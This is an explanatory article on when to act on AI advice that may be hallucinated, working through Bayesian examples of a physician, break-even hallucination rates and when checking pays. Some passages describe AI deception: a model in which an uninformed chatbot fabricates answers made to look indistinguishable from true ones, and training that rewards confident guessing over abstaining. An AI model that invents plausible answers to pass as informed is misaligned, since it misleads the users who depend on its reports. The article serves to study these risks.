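# Hallucination Rates and the Decision to Trust AI Advice

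## What a hallucinating signal is and which decisions it affects

An AI hallucination is a plausible, confident output that has no basis in fact or in the evidence available to the system. For example, a system may cite a court decision that was never issued or give a drug dose that appears in no guideline. The term applies mostly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce likely sequences of words. Engineers study why hallucinations occur and how to make them rarer. Economists study when a user should act on an answer if some share of the answers is hallucinated and the user cannot tell which ones. Their models include the hallucination rate along with the stakes of the decision, the odds before any advice and the cost of checking.

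The problem became pressing once general-purpose chatbots entered professional work, after the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. The maker of a tool that reads one kind of scan can measure how often it errs, but no single error rate covers a chatbot that takes questions about surgery, contract law and bridge design. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) builds its economic model around experts who face this problem, such as a physician making a diagnosis, a lawyer weighing a settlement against a trial, or an engineer with a new design. Courts have already sanctioned lawyers over invented citations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its own chatbot. *Evaluating large language models for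 accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that hallucination persists in state-of-the-art systems.

### False answers and baseless answers

Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" covers. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. In research on automatic summaries, it came to mean any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. With chatbots, the usual meaning shifted toward fluent statements that are factually wrong. *HAD* (2025), a paper on software that detects hallucinations, combines these meanings by defining a hallucination as output that appears credible but is either incorrect or unfaithful to the material provided.

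The various definitions of hallucination use two different tests, whether an output is true and whether it has a basis. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the first and describes hallucinations as "plausible falsehoods", though it notes the rival definition, under which an output is a hallucination if nothing in the training data or the prompt grounds it. The tests give different results for lucky guesses. If a chatbot invents a study and derives a diagnosis from it that happens to be right, the diagnosis is a hallucination under the second test but not the first. De Chiara and colleagues adopt the second. In their model, the system is reliable when the information behind its answer is exact and unreliable otherwise, and they point out that an unreliable answer can still be correct.

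For someone deciding whether to take advice, an answer's basis is a better test than its truth, since a lucky answer gives no reason to expect the next one to be right. But basis is much harder to observe. Truth can be looked up if everyone agrees where to look, and Liu and colleagues show that this agreement can't be assumed. Suppose a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives answers that he is fictional and has no address. That answer is a hallucination when checked against the passage but correct when checked against the real world.

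An admission of ignorance is not a hallucination on either test. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for confident incorrect responses. Only 35 percent of the papers it audited define hallucination that way. The audit covered text-based work with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Models can abstain when uncertain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* stresses, but training and testing have tended to reward guessing over abstaining.

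### Noise, bias and old information

A bathroom scale that misses by up to half a kilogram is noisy, but every reading carries some information, and averaging several readings shrinks the error. A hallucinating source is more like a scale that usually shows the exact weight but occasionally shows a number unrelated to it. Asking such a source again helps only sometimes. Kim and colleagues found that rewording a question without adding information removes some wrong answers, while others persist under every rewording, instruction and setting they tried.

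Bias is error in a consistent direction. If a system overstated the surgical risk of every elderly patient by the same amount, a physician who knew the amount could subtract it. The physician could not correct a hallucinated answer this way, because it is not based on anything. In practice, the user may not know which kind of error an answer contains. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) starts from a user who cannot tell whether a recommendation is merely noisy, systematically biased or actively harmful.

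Outdated information is the hardest of the three to separate from hallucination. A system that repeats a guideline withdrawn last year has a real source for its answer, and the source's date reveals the error. But outdated training data also causes hallucination. Kim and colleagues name the knowledge cut-off, the date at which a model's training data end, as one reason models fabricate. De Chiara and colleagues list biased, outdated and incomplete data among the causes of an unreliable answer, which they treat as no better than a coin toss. That seems too harsh for a withdrawn guideline, which will usually do better than chance, so their model fits invented material best.

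### One hundred patients

Economists use the word signal for advice or information that may change a decision-maker's belief about the state of the world. For a physician considering a risky operation, the state is good if the operation would help the patient and bad if it would do harm. The base rate, written *q*, is the probability of the bad state before any advice. De Chiara and colleagues set it at 30 percent in a numerical example, so the operation would harm 30 of 100 such patients and help the other 70.

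The physician consults an AI system, which returns either "all clear" or a warning. The system's reliability, written *ρ*, is the probability that its answer rests on sound information, and the hallucination rate is *h* = 1 − *ρ*. In this model, a sound answer is always right, and a baseless one is equally likely to be "all clear" or a warning, whatever the patient's condition. If *ρ* is 80 percent, 100 answers divide on average as follows.

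| Answer | Operation would harm | Operation would help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound "all clear" | 0 | 56 | 56 |
| Baseless "all clear" | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Sound warning | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Baseless warning | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The physician receives 66 all-clears, and 3 of them are false. For a patient with an all-clear the probability of harm has therefore dropped from 30 percent to 3 in 66, or about 4.5 percent. This revised probability is the posterior, and the rule that produces it is Bayes' rule. In symbols, the probability that the state is good after an all-clear is

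(1 + *ρ*)(1 − *q*) / [(1 + *ρ*)(1 − *q*) + (1 − *ρ*)*q*].

After a warning, the probability of harm rises to 27 in 34, or about 79 percent.

The decision to operate also depends on the value of each outcome. The expected payoff of an action is the probability-weighted average of its possible payoffs. In the same illustration, an operation brings the physician 4 units. If it goes wrong, the patient also suffers 20 units of harm and the physician loses 4 in reputation, for a net payoff of −20. Not operating yields zero. Assume that the physician counts the patient's harm as fully as her own, as she would if she had to pay for it. Operating on all 100 patients without advice would yield 70 × 4 − 30 × 20 = −320, so she would operate on none. Operating on the 66 with an all-clear yields 63 × 4 − 3 × 20 = 192, or 1.92 for each of the 100 patients (before the cost of the system), so the advice is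 worth having even though one answer in five has no basis.

All of that gain comes from the all-clears, because a warning only confirms what the physician would have done anyway. With a base rate of 10 percent, however, operating on everyone would yield 90 × 4 − 10 × 20 = 160, so she would operate by default and only a warning could change her decision. The same system would issue 18 warnings per 100 patients, 9 of them false. She should still heed them, because operating on those 18 patients would yield 9 × 4 − 9 × 20 = −144, but half of the patients turned away would have benefited. Which kind of hallucination causes harm therefore depends on what the user would have done without advice.

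### The user sees the answer but not its type

The physician never sees the table's distinction between baseless all-clears and the rest. Of her 66 all-clears, 10 are baseless, and nothing in the wording marks them. Blanchard and colleagues note that correct and hallucinated responses can both be fluent, confident and rhetorically coherent. Kim and colleagues regard confident errors as the more dangerous kind because they give the reader no cue to check.

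An economic model in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) suggests that the resemblance can result from how people select AI systems. A user compares the answers of two chatbots, only one of which has the relevant information, and tries to pick the informed one. Each chatbot earns a reward only if the user picks it. In the outcome that is best for the user, the informed chatbot reports the truth and the uninformed one produces answers with the same overall distribution as the true ones. The user therefore can't identify the uninformed chatbot by the style or range of its answers, and can catch it only when an answer contradicts something she already knows. For example, a reader who knows that Roman numerals had no zero can catch a sham historian.

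How often that works depends on her own knowledge. The true answer lies between −1 and 1, and the user's rough idea of it may be off by up to *ε*, where *ε* is at most 1. She then picks the informed chatbot with probability 1 − *ε*/2 + *ε*²/6, which is two thirds when *ε* is 1 and about 95 percent when *ε* is 0.1. In the simplest version of the model, the distributions match exactly. In several extensions, the baseless answers cluster closer to what the user already finds plausible, where she is least likely to detect them from her own knowledge.

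### Why the hallucination rate is not the error rate

Of the 20 baseless answers in the table, 10 are right, so the system hallucinates 20 percent of the time but errs 10 percent of the time. If each hallucinated answer is a coin toss between two options, the error rate is half the hallucination rate, or (1 − *ρ*)/2, and an answer is correct with probability (1 + *ρ*)/2.

A baseless answer is less likely to be right by luck when there are more possible answers. If it is a random pick from *n* options, only one of them right, the error rate is (1 − *ρ*)(1 − 1/*n*). Kalai and colleagues give the example of birthdays. For each person, 364 dates are wrong and one is right, so an invented birthday is almost always false, and the error rate nearly equals the rate of baseless answers. A system that invents answers equally often on yes-or-no questions and on dates could therefore have very different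 error rates on the two.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that a baseless answer is a coin toss. If every baseless answer were instead an all-clear, the 20 baseless answers would go to 14 patients whom the operation would help and 6 whom it would harm. Total errors would drop from 10 to 6 per hundred, because "all clear" is more often correct. But the false all-clears would double from 3 to 6, and the physician's payoff would fall from 192 to 70 × 4 − 6 × 20 = 160. The system would be more accurate but less useful, and a published accuracy figure would not show this unless it came with a breakdown of the errors by direction.

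If nobody checks the answers, the system in the table leads to the same posteriors as an ordinary noisy test that is right 90 percent of the time. But unlike a reading from a noisy scale, each answer from a hallucinating system is one of two types, sound or baseless, and the user can try to find out which.

### Four choices

The user first decides whether to consult the system. Consulting it takes time or money, and can be worthwhile only if some possible answer would change what the user does. After getting an answer, the user can follow it, check it or ignore it.

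A user who follows the answer acts on the posterior, operating after an all-clear but not after a warning. Ignoring the answer means acting on the base rate as if no answer had come, not doing the opposite of what the system recommends. Dworczak and Smolin treat full acceptance and complete disregard as the two ends of a scale. In between, a user may follow advice only up to a limit.

Checking means spending resources to find out whether the answer is a hallucination. In the model of De Chiara and colleagues, a check exposes a hallucination with some probability, written *m*, and never flags a sound answer. A clean result therefore makes a hallucination less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the check exposes a hallucination, the physician is left with the base rate, a 30 percent risk of harm. This does not show that the operation is dangerous, since it would help 7 of the 10 patients in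 the table who received baseless all-clears. She declines to operate because she has lost her reason to think that this patient is one of those it would help.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude toward the system, while reliance is acting on its advice, and people often have one without the other. Blanchard and colleagues separate skepticism (recognizing that a response may be wrong or need checking), verification and reliance. They observe that people may use an answer they doubt, or reject one without finding an error in it. All 18 studies they classify examine reliance, but six examine verification and only two examine skepticism, so researchers often have to infer a change in what people think from a change in what they do.

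Over-reliance means following bad advice, and under-reliance means rejecting good advice. Both definitions depend on whether the advice was good, which the user could not know at the time. A physician who operates on one of the 3 falsely cleared patients has over-relied by this definition, but her reasoning may have been sound, since 63 of the 66 all-clears were correct.

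## Calculating the hallucination rate at which advice is still worth following

De Chiara and colleagues' model gives a formula for the highest hallucination rate at which a user should still follow unchecked advice. The user chooses between a safe action, worth 0, and a risky one, worth *V*. In the bad state, the risky action also causes harm *H* to someone else and a personal loss *d* to the user, such as damage to her reputation. The total loss to weigh against *V* is therefore *L* = *H* + *d*. As before, the bad state has probability *q*, and the signal is exact with probability *ρ* and otherwise a coin toss.

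For the physician, the risky action is the operation. Let *V* = 10, *H* = 60, *d* = 40 and *q* = 0.3, so the stakes are higher than in the earlier illustration. A successful operation is then worth 10, and a harmful one is worth 10 − 100 = −90. These values and the results computed from them are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

### The break-even rate

The physician gains from operating, on average, if *V* exceeds the risk of harm times *L*, so she should operate when the risk is below *V*/*L*, or 10 percent. Without advice the risk is 30 percent, so she declines. The advice can help her only if an all-clear brings the risk below 10 percent.

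A patient whom the operation would help gets an all-clear with probability (1 + *ρ*)/2, and one whom it would harm with probability (1 − *ρ*)/2. The risk that remains after an all-clear is therefore

*q*(1 − *ρ*) / [*q*(1 − *ρ*) + (1 − *q*)(1 + *ρ*)].

This is below *V*/*L* whenever (1 − *q*)(1 + *ρ*)*V* is greater than *q*(1 − *ρ*)(*L* − *V*), that is, whenever the gains from operating on cleared patients outweigh the losses. Solving for *ρ* gives the threshold:

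*ρ* = (*qL* − *V*) / [*qL* − *V* + 2(1 − *q*)*V*].

In the example, *qL* − *V* is 20 and 2(1 − *q*)*V* is 14, so the threshold is 20/34, or 0.588. The physician should follow an all-clear as long as the system hallucinates less than 41 percent of the time. This limit is high, even though a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, because half of the baseless answers are warnings. A baseless warning at most leads her to skip an operation that she would not have performed without the advice.

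The highest tolerable hallucination rate has a simpler form, 2*A*/(*A* + *B*), where *A* = (1 − *q*)*V* is the expected gain from the patients whom surgery would help and *B* = *q*(*L* − *V*) is the expected loss from those it would harm. Here *A* is 7 and *B* is 27, so the limit is 14/34.

The value of the advice per patient is 7 − 17*h*, so each additional percentage point of hallucination reduces it by 0.17. At a rate of 20 percent, the advice is worth 3.6. If the system charged 1 unit per patient, the physician should stop buying advice at a rate of 35 percent, but she should still follow an answer she had already paid for at rates up to 41 percent.

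Part of her loss comes from not knowing which answers are baseless. If the system said "I don't know" in the 20 percent of cases where it now hallucinates, the physician would operate on the 56 patients in 100 with a sound all-clear, for an average of 5.6 per patient instead of 3.6. Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*. A user who sees a signal but not its source learns exactly what she would learn from the average source. A mixture of perfect and worthless answers is therefore no better for her than consistently mediocre ones, although a user who can see the source prefers the mixture.

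### Borderline cases tolerate the most hallucination

The limit depends heavily on the base rate. If 60 percent of patients would suffer harm, the physician can tolerate a hallucination rate of at most 14 percent. At a hallucination rate of 20 percent, an all-clear would leave a 14 percent risk of harm, which is too high to operate. She should therefore disregard the system's all-clears for patients with a high base rate of harm, even if she should act on them for patients with a lower one.

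At a base rate of 5 percent she operates by default, and only a warning can change her decision. De Chiara and colleagues call an activity low-risk when *q* is no higher than *V*/*L*, and their threshold for heeding a warning is

*ρ* = (*V* − *qL*) / [*V* − *qL* + 2*q*(*L* − *V*)].

This comes to 5/14, or 0.357, so a warning is worth following up to a hallucination rate of 64 percent. Close to that limit, nine warnings in ten would be false. The physician should still decline to operate, because she loses 10 by obeying a false warning and 90 by ignoring a true one.

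| Base rate of harm | Decision without advice | Answer that can change it | Highest tolerable hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Operate | Warning | 17% |
| 5% | Operate | Warning | 64% |
| 10% | Indifferent | Either | Any rate below 100% |
| 30% | Decline | All-clear | 41% |
| 60% | Decline | All-clear | 14% |
| 90% | Decline | All-clear | 2% |

Every limit in the table is twice the smaller of *A* and *B*, divided by their sum. The limit peaks at a base rate of 10 percent, where *A* and *B* are equal. At that rate, the physician has no reason to prefer either action without the answer, so even slight evidence is worth following. As the base rate favors one action more strongly, an answer must be more reliable to justify switching to the other.

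For the same reason, higher stakes do not always require a more reliable system. Doubling *L* to 200 lowers the limit from 41 to 22 percent at a 30 percent base rate, but at 5 percent, the larger loss turns an easy decision into a borderline one and raises the limit from 64 to just under 100 percent. The limit also depends on whose losses the user counts. If liability rules let the physician ignore the patient's harm and consider only her own loss of 40, she would follow all-clears at a 30 percent base rate up to a hallucination rate of 87.5 percent.

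These limits assume that the user's estimate of *ρ* is correct. *Confidence and Organizations* (2026) models a person who acts as though a signal were more or less reliable than it is. In the physician's case, a misjudgment does damage only if her estimate and the true rate fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If she believes the rate is 20 percent and it is really 35, she is still right to follow all-clears. If it is really 50 percent, she loses 1.5 per patient by following them. The opposite mistake is worse here. If she believes the rate is 50 percent and it is really 20, she ignores the system and forgoes 3.6 per patient.

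### Baseless answers may lean one way

The limit, like the payoffs in the earlier illustration, is sensitive to the coin-toss assumption. Let *g* be the share of baseless answers that are all-clears, whatever the patient's condition. For a physician who declines by default, the highest tolerable hallucination rate is then *A*/[*A* + *g*(*B* − *A*)]. This is again 41 percent when *g* is one half, but it falls to 26 percent when every baseless answer is an all-clear.

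In an appendix, De Chiara and colleagues consider a change that raises the tolerable hallucination rate. They allow *n* possible states, only one of which is good, and assume an unreliable system picks among them at random. A baseless answer is then an all-clear with probability 1/*n*. With four states, the physician could tolerate a hallucination rate of 58 percent. As *n* grows, an all-clear comes close to proof that the state is good, because a random pick would rarely select the good one.

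That conclusion holds only if the system picks at random. A chatbot that tends to reassure would give many baseless all-clears no matter how many diagnoses were possible, so the 26 percent limit would be the safer guide.

### One average rate, different doubt about each answer

The chance that an answer is baseless depends on what the answer is, and can differ from the overall hallucination rate. In the table of 100 patients, the overall rate was 20 percent, but 10 of the 66 all-clears (15 percent) and 10 of the 34 warnings (29 percent) were baseless. The gap can be much wider when the answer is a number, because a number can be close to what the user expected or far from it.

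Suppose the physician asks the system for the right dose of a drug. Among patients like hers, the right dose follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 milligrams and a standard deviation of 20. The system reports the exact dose with probability 0.8. Otherwise it invents a number from a wider normal distribution, with the same mean but a standard deviation of 60. (These figures are also illustrative.)

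She compares the two ways a report of 110 could have come about. The probability density of a right dose of 110 is 0.0176, and multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.0141. The density of an invented 110 is 0.0066, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.0013. The chance that the report is a hallucination is the second product divided by the sum of both, or about 9 percent. For a report of 160, the products are 0.00018 and 0.00081, and the chance rises to about 82 percent because few patients need 160 milligrams but the system often invents numbers of that size.

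If a report is *z* standard deviations (of 20 milligrams) from the mean, the odds that it is a hallucination are exp(4*z*²/9)/12. The odds are even at about 53 and 147 milligrams. The physician learns nothing about the patient from a hallucinated report, so her best estimate is an average of the report, weighted by the chance that it is accurate, and the mean of 100 milligrams, weighted by the chance that it is hallucinated.

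| Reported dose (mg) | Chance of hallucination | Best estimate (mg) | Best estimate if invented doses follow the true distribution (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 9% | 109 | 108 |
| 140 | 33% | 127 | 132 |
| 160 | 82% | 111 | 148 |
| 180 | 99% | 101 | 164 |

The third column rises and then falls. A report of 140 moves the physician's estimate further than a report of 180, which she can practically ignore. *With a Grain of Salt* (2023) finds a similar pattern in a model of stock prices and news that may be false. In that model, better outside news about a company that discloses nothing does not necessarily raise its price, partly because the company chose to stay silent.

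The last column uses a signal that economists call truth or noise and commonly trace to Lewis and Sappington (1994), *Supplying Information to Facilitate Price Discrimination*. The signal equals the true state with probability *ρ* and is otherwise an independent draw from the same distribution as the true state. A dose of 160 is therefore as common among invented doses as among true ones. The chance that a report is hallucinated is 20 percent whatever dose it gives, so the physician always puts a weight of 0.8 on the report and 0.2 on the mean.

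A constant weight also appears in models of ordinary noise. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a decision-maker who treats the recommendations of a human adviser and an AI as the truth plus a random error, and weighs each by how precise she believes it to be. If the error in the dose had a standard deviation of 10 milligrams, this method would give the same estimates as the last column of the table, but the remaining uncertainty would be different. After a report of 160 from a source with ordinary noise, the right dose is probably near 148. If the source instead reports either the truth or noise, there is an 80 percent chance that the right dose is exactly 160 and a 20 percent chance that the report is irrelevant and the right dose is probably nearer 100. A dose of 148 then minimizes the average squared error but is unlikely to be right.

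How a user should treat a surprising number depends on which of these assumptions fits a real chatbot. If inventions are often far from what the user expects, a surprising number should make the user more suspicious. With a truth-or-noise source, such as the uninformed chatbot of Hörner and Onuchic, surprise does not help the user tell truth from invention. If inventions cluster close to what the user expects, as in some extensions of their model, a surprising number is more likely to be sound. For example, if invented doses had a standard deviation of only 10 milligrams, a report of 110 would have a 26 percent chance of being a hallucination, and a report of 160 would almost certainly be sound. A user who does not know how the inventions are spread cannot make this calculation and may prefer a rule that limits the damage from the worst errors.

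### When the system invents only if there is nothing to find

The finance paper *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* describes a different kind of hallucination. Investors use an AI system to read what companies disclose. The system never misses a real disclosure, but when a company discloses nothing, the system treats unrelated evidence as news and reports a random figure from the same distribution as true company values. Its only errors are therefore false positives, and their frequency depends on how many companies disclose nothing.

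Companies' choices about whether to disclose their value give the investor extra information about each report. The paper shows that when every investor uses AI, companies disclose only if their value is above average. Suppose 100 companies have values spread evenly from 0 to 100. The top 50 disclose, and the system invents figures for the other 50, about 25 of them below 50 and 25 above. Any report below 50 must be a hallucination, since no company would have disclosed such a value. About a third of the reports above 50 are hallucinations (25 of 75).

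For a report of 80, Bayes' rule gives an expected value of about 62, which is two thirds of 80 plus one third of 25, the average value of a silent company. The paper's pricing formula puts a weight of only one half on the report, which gives 52.5. That appears to be an error, because prices computed with it would average about 44 over all reports, while the companies are worth 50 on average. With the corrected weight, investors still discount real disclosures because some reports are invented.

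If the physician's system made only false positives, it would flag every danger in a patient's record, so its all-clears would always be right, but it would sometimes flag an irrelevant note as a danger. At a base rate of 30 percent, following it would never be worse than ignoring it, however often it gave false warnings, although each one would deprive a patient of a useful operation. At a base rate of 5 percent, she should stop heeding its warnings once it gave false ones for more than 47 percent of the patients whom surgery would help.

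Real systems probably make both kinds of error. The finance paper reports 10,000 queries to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, about companies' earnings forecasts for 2020. The model supplied a forecast in 61.5 percent of the queries about companies that had issued none, and failed to supply one in 23.3 percent of the queries about companies that had. False positives were more common, as the theory assumes, but an answer of "no forecast" could also be wrong.

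### Adding one's own judgement

The physician has so far relied on the base rate and the system alone. She may also examine the patient and form a view of her own. One way to allow for this is to compare how well the user would do alone with how well she would do after consulting the system. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) derives a break-even level of trust for AI models that decide whether to consult other AI agents. Let *κ* be the model's success rate on its own, *r* its success rate with sound advice, and *δ* the amount by which unsound advice lowers its success. Consulting pays if the advice is sound with a probability of at least

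*δ* / (*r* + *δ* − *κ*).

The formula shows why experts should require more reliable advice. Suppose someone who is right 85 percent of the time alone adopts whatever the system answers. She is always right when the advice is sound, but when it is baseless she is right only 50 percent of the time, 35 points below her own accuracy. She can therefore tolerate a hallucination rate of at most 30 percent. An expert who is right 95 percent of the time alone can tolerate at most 10 percent.

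If the physician simply adopts the system's answer, though, she ignores what she knows. Suppose the operation is equally likely to help or harm, and the physician is right 85 percent of the time. The AI system is right 90 percent of the time, which corresponds to a hallucination rate of 20 percent. If their errors are independent, the system is right and the physician wrong in 13.5 percent of cases, and the reverse is true in 8.5 percent. They therefore disagree in 22 percent of cases, and when they do, the system's answer has a 61 percent chance of being right. When they agree, their shared answer has a 98 percent chance of being right.

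Her opinion is valuable because some surgical mistakes are worse than others. If all mistakes were equally bad, it would never change the decision, because the system's answer is more likely to be right even when she disagrees with it. If harm and no harm are equally likely beforehand, the risk of harm after an all-clear from the system is 10 percent. That is her break-even point, so she gains nothing on average by following the advice alone. Her own judgement alone is also not accurate enough to justify operating. If she operates only when both she and the system favor it, the risk falls to 2 percent and the average payoff rises to 3.15 per patient.

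An answer is also more likely to be baseless if she disagrees with it. A baseless answer contradicts her half the time, while a sound one contradicts her only when she is wrong, which is 15 percent of the time. The chance that an answer is baseless is therefore 45 percent when she disagrees with it and 13 percent when she agrees. If she can check only some of the answers, it makes more sense to check those she disagrees with.

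These figures assume that the physician's and the system's errors are independent. They will not be if both learned from the same mistaken guideline, or if she read the system's answer before forming her own view. Suppose both are wrong together in 5 percent of cases instead of 1.5 percent, with each as accurate as before. The chance that a shared answer is wrong rises from 2 to 6 percent, and the payoff from operating when both agree drops to 1.75 per patient. Disagreement becomes rarer, and the chance that the system is right when they disagree rises to 67 percent. In the extreme case where the physician is wrong whenever the system is, a shared all-clear leaves a risk of 10.5 percent, and she should not operate on it.

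At a base rate of 60 percent, one all-clear from a system with a 20 percent hallucination rate was not enough to justify surgery. Two all-clears from independent systems of that quality would reduce the risk to about 2 percent. Immorlica and colleagues show more generally that, when there are only two possible states, enough independent signals can make up for not knowing which sources are good. But two chatbots trained on much the same text may make the same errors, in which case the second all-clear would add little.

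Some systems attach a confidence figure to each answer. These figures are calibrated if answers marked "90 percent" are right 90 percent of the time. According to *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), earlier work proved that a rational expert who trusts the system more when its confidence is higher may never reach the best decisions, even if the figures are calibrated. Experiments linked better results to closer agreement between the system's confidence and the expert's own.

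A calibrated figure is hard to apply because it averages over cases that look different to the expert. Suppose the system clears 100 patients for surgery and gives each all-clear a 90 percent chance of being right. The all-clear is right for 49 of the 50 patients who also look healthy to the physician, and for 41 of the 50 who worry her. The 90 percent figure is accurate overall, but the risk that an all-clear is wrong is 2 percent in the first group and 18 percent in the second. If the break-even risk is 10 percent, she should operate only on patients in the first group.

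## Deciding when to check the answer

Besides following or ignoring an all-clear, the physician can check it, for instance by looking up the studies that the system cites. In the model of De Chiara and colleagues, checking lowers her payoff by *k*, whatever the check finds. Again for illustration, let *k* be 1, a tenth of what a successful operation is worth, and let *m*, the chance that a check exposes a hallucination, be 0.8.

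At a hallucination rate of 20 percent, 10 of the 66 all-clears per 100 patients are baseless. Checking all 66 uses up 66 units and exposes 8 of the 10. The physician then cancels eight operations, which on average would have harmed 2.4 patients and helped 5.6. She avoids losses of 216 units and gives up gains of 56, which leaves her 94 units ahead after subtracting the 66 for the checks. Checking therefore raises the value of the advice from 3.6 to 4.54 units per patient. A patient whose all-clear passes the check has a 1 percent risk of harm, down from 4.5 percent before the check.

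She has no reason to check the warnings, because she would decline even if a check exposed one as baseless.

### Ignore, check or follow

Let *b* be the chance that an all-clear is baseless. Operating after a sound all-clear is worth *V*, or 10. Operating after a baseless one, which leaves the risk at 30 percent, is worth *V* − *qL* on average, or −20. Following all-clears without checking is therefore worth 10(1 − *b*) − 20*b* on average, or 10 − 30*b*.

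If the physician checks, they gain 9 when the all-clear is sound. When it is baseless, they lose 1 for the check. The check also misses one in five baseless all-clears, and each miss loses another 20, so the average loss is 5. Checking therefore gains an average of 9(1 − *b*) − 5*b*, or 9 − 14*b*, while ignoring the all-clear gains nothing. Checking is better than following the all-clear when *b* is above 1/16 (about 6 percent), and better than ignoring it when *b* is below 9/14 (about 64 percent).

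In symbols, checking beats following when *bm*(*qL* − *V*) is greater than *k*. The chance *b* equals (1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ* − 2*qρ*), and substituting this gives the reliability above which the physician should stop checking:

*ρ* = [*m*(*qL* − *V*) − *k*] / [*m*(*qL* − *V*) − *k* + 2(1 − *q*)*k*].

Checking beats ignoring when (1 − *b*)(*V* − *k*) is greater than *b*[(1 − *m*)(*qL* − *V*) + *k*]. The same substitution gives the reliability below which she should ignore all-clears altogether:

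*ρ* = [(1 − *m*)(*qL* − *V*) + *k*] / [(1 − *m*)(*qL* − *V*) + *k* + 2(1 − *q*)(*V* − *k*)].

In the example, the bounds are 15/16.4, or 0.915, and 5/17.6, or 0.284. The physician should follow all-clears without checking if the system hallucinates less than about 8.5 percent of the time, check them if the rate is between 8.5 and 72 percent, and ignore them if it is higher. Checking makes the system usable at hallucination rates up to 72 percent, compared with 41 percent without checks.

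| Hallucination rate | Payoff per patient, unchecked | Payoff per patient, checked | Best choice | Patients harmed under the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.66 | 6.12 | Follow | 0.30% |
| 7% | 5.81 | 5.68 | Follow | 1.05% |
| 10% | 5.30 | 5.42 | Check | 0.30% |
| 20% | 3.60 | 4.54 | Check | 0.60% |
| 50% | −1.50 | 1.90 | Check | 1.50% |
| 80% | −6.60 | −0.74 | Ignore | 0% |

A check is worth most at the 41 percent limit, where the physician is torn between following an unchecked all-clear and ignoring it. At that point *b* equals *V*/(*qL*), or one third. If a check does not pay there, it pays nowhere, so checking is worthwhile at some level of reliability only if

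*m*/*k* ≥ *qL* / [*V*(*qL* − *V*)].

The right-hand side is 0.15 in the example. A check that costs 1 must therefore catch at least 15 percent of hallucinations, and one that catches 80 percent must cost no more than 5.33. Even well below that limit, a higher cost narrows the range of hallucination rates at which the physician should check. At a cost of 3, that range is 24 to 58 percent.

The upper bound depends on *ρ* and *m*, and the physician may know neither. But she can decide whether to keep checking by counting how often her checks expose a hallucination. As long as she would otherwise follow all-clears, checking is worthwhile if the share of checks that do so is above *k*/(*qL* − *V*), or one in 20 here. Establishing that the share has dropped below a limit takes many checks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an analysis of how much time AI saves, gives the rule of thumb that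 for 95 percent confidence, the number of clean checks in a row must be about three divided by the limit. The physician would need about 60. Once she stops checking, she no longer learns whether the system has changed.

When the base rate of harm is 5 percent and she operates by default, she should check the warnings instead if the hallucination rate is between 3 and 82 percent. At a hallucination rate of 20 percent, she would check 14 answers per 100 patients rather than 66.

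### A better system can cause more harm

Suppose the system's reliability rises from 0.90 to 0.93. At 0.90, the physician checks every all-clear, and 0.3 percent of patients suffer harm. At 0.93, she no longer checks, and the share harmed more than triples to 1.05 percent, even though the system hallucinates less often. The expected payoff per patient still rises, from 5.42 to 5.81.

Among 10,000 patients, the number harmed rises from 30 to 105, a loss of 6,750 units. The physician saves 6,800 units by skipping the checks. She also performs 385 more helpful operations that checking would have led her to reject, which adds 3,850. The total gain is 3,900. Since *L* already includes the patient's harm in full, skipping the checks is a rational trade, not a lapse. Someone who finds it unacceptable should set a higher value on the harm, which would also raise the reliability at which checking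 stops. With the current values, the share of patients harmed returns to 0.3 percent only when the hallucination rate falls to 2 percent.

The trade is not defensible if the physician ignores losses that fall on others. If she counted only her own loss of 40, she would stop checking once the hallucination rate fell below 70 percent. At a rate of 20 percent, 3 percent of patients would then suffer harm instead of 0.6 percent, and the payoff, counting everyone's losses, would be 3.6 instead of 4.54. De Chiara and colleagues warn that better technology can backfire if people stop making checks that are still worthwhile.

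Overestimating the system's reliability has a similar effect. If she believes that it hallucinates 7 percent of the time and the true rate is 15 percent, she skips checks that would have been worthwhile. Harm follows in 2.25 percent of cases instead of 0.45 percent, and she loses 0.53 per patient. Underestimating its reliability does less damage once she can check. If she believes the rate is 50 percent when it is 20 percent, she checks the answer instead of ignoring the system, and checking is the right choice at either rate.

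Lijo tested the effect of overestimating an AI's reliability by having an AI reviewer check short financial briefs, written by another AI, against company filings. Thirty percent of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it caught every error. When he told it the rate was 3 percent, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The experiment used a single AI model with the costs of checking written into its instructions, so it supports the logic of the decision model more than any claim about people.

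The jump in harm also depends on users either checking an answer fully or not checking it at all. In Lijo's own model, the user decides how long to search for an error, and each further minute of searching is less likely to find one. A user who knows the error rate searches for less time as the system improves, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong stays constant. That share starts to fall only when errors are so rare that checking would take more time than it saves. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours, this happens below an error rate of 0.85 percent. Improving the system saves time above that rate and makes the work safer below it, but never makes the work more dangerous.

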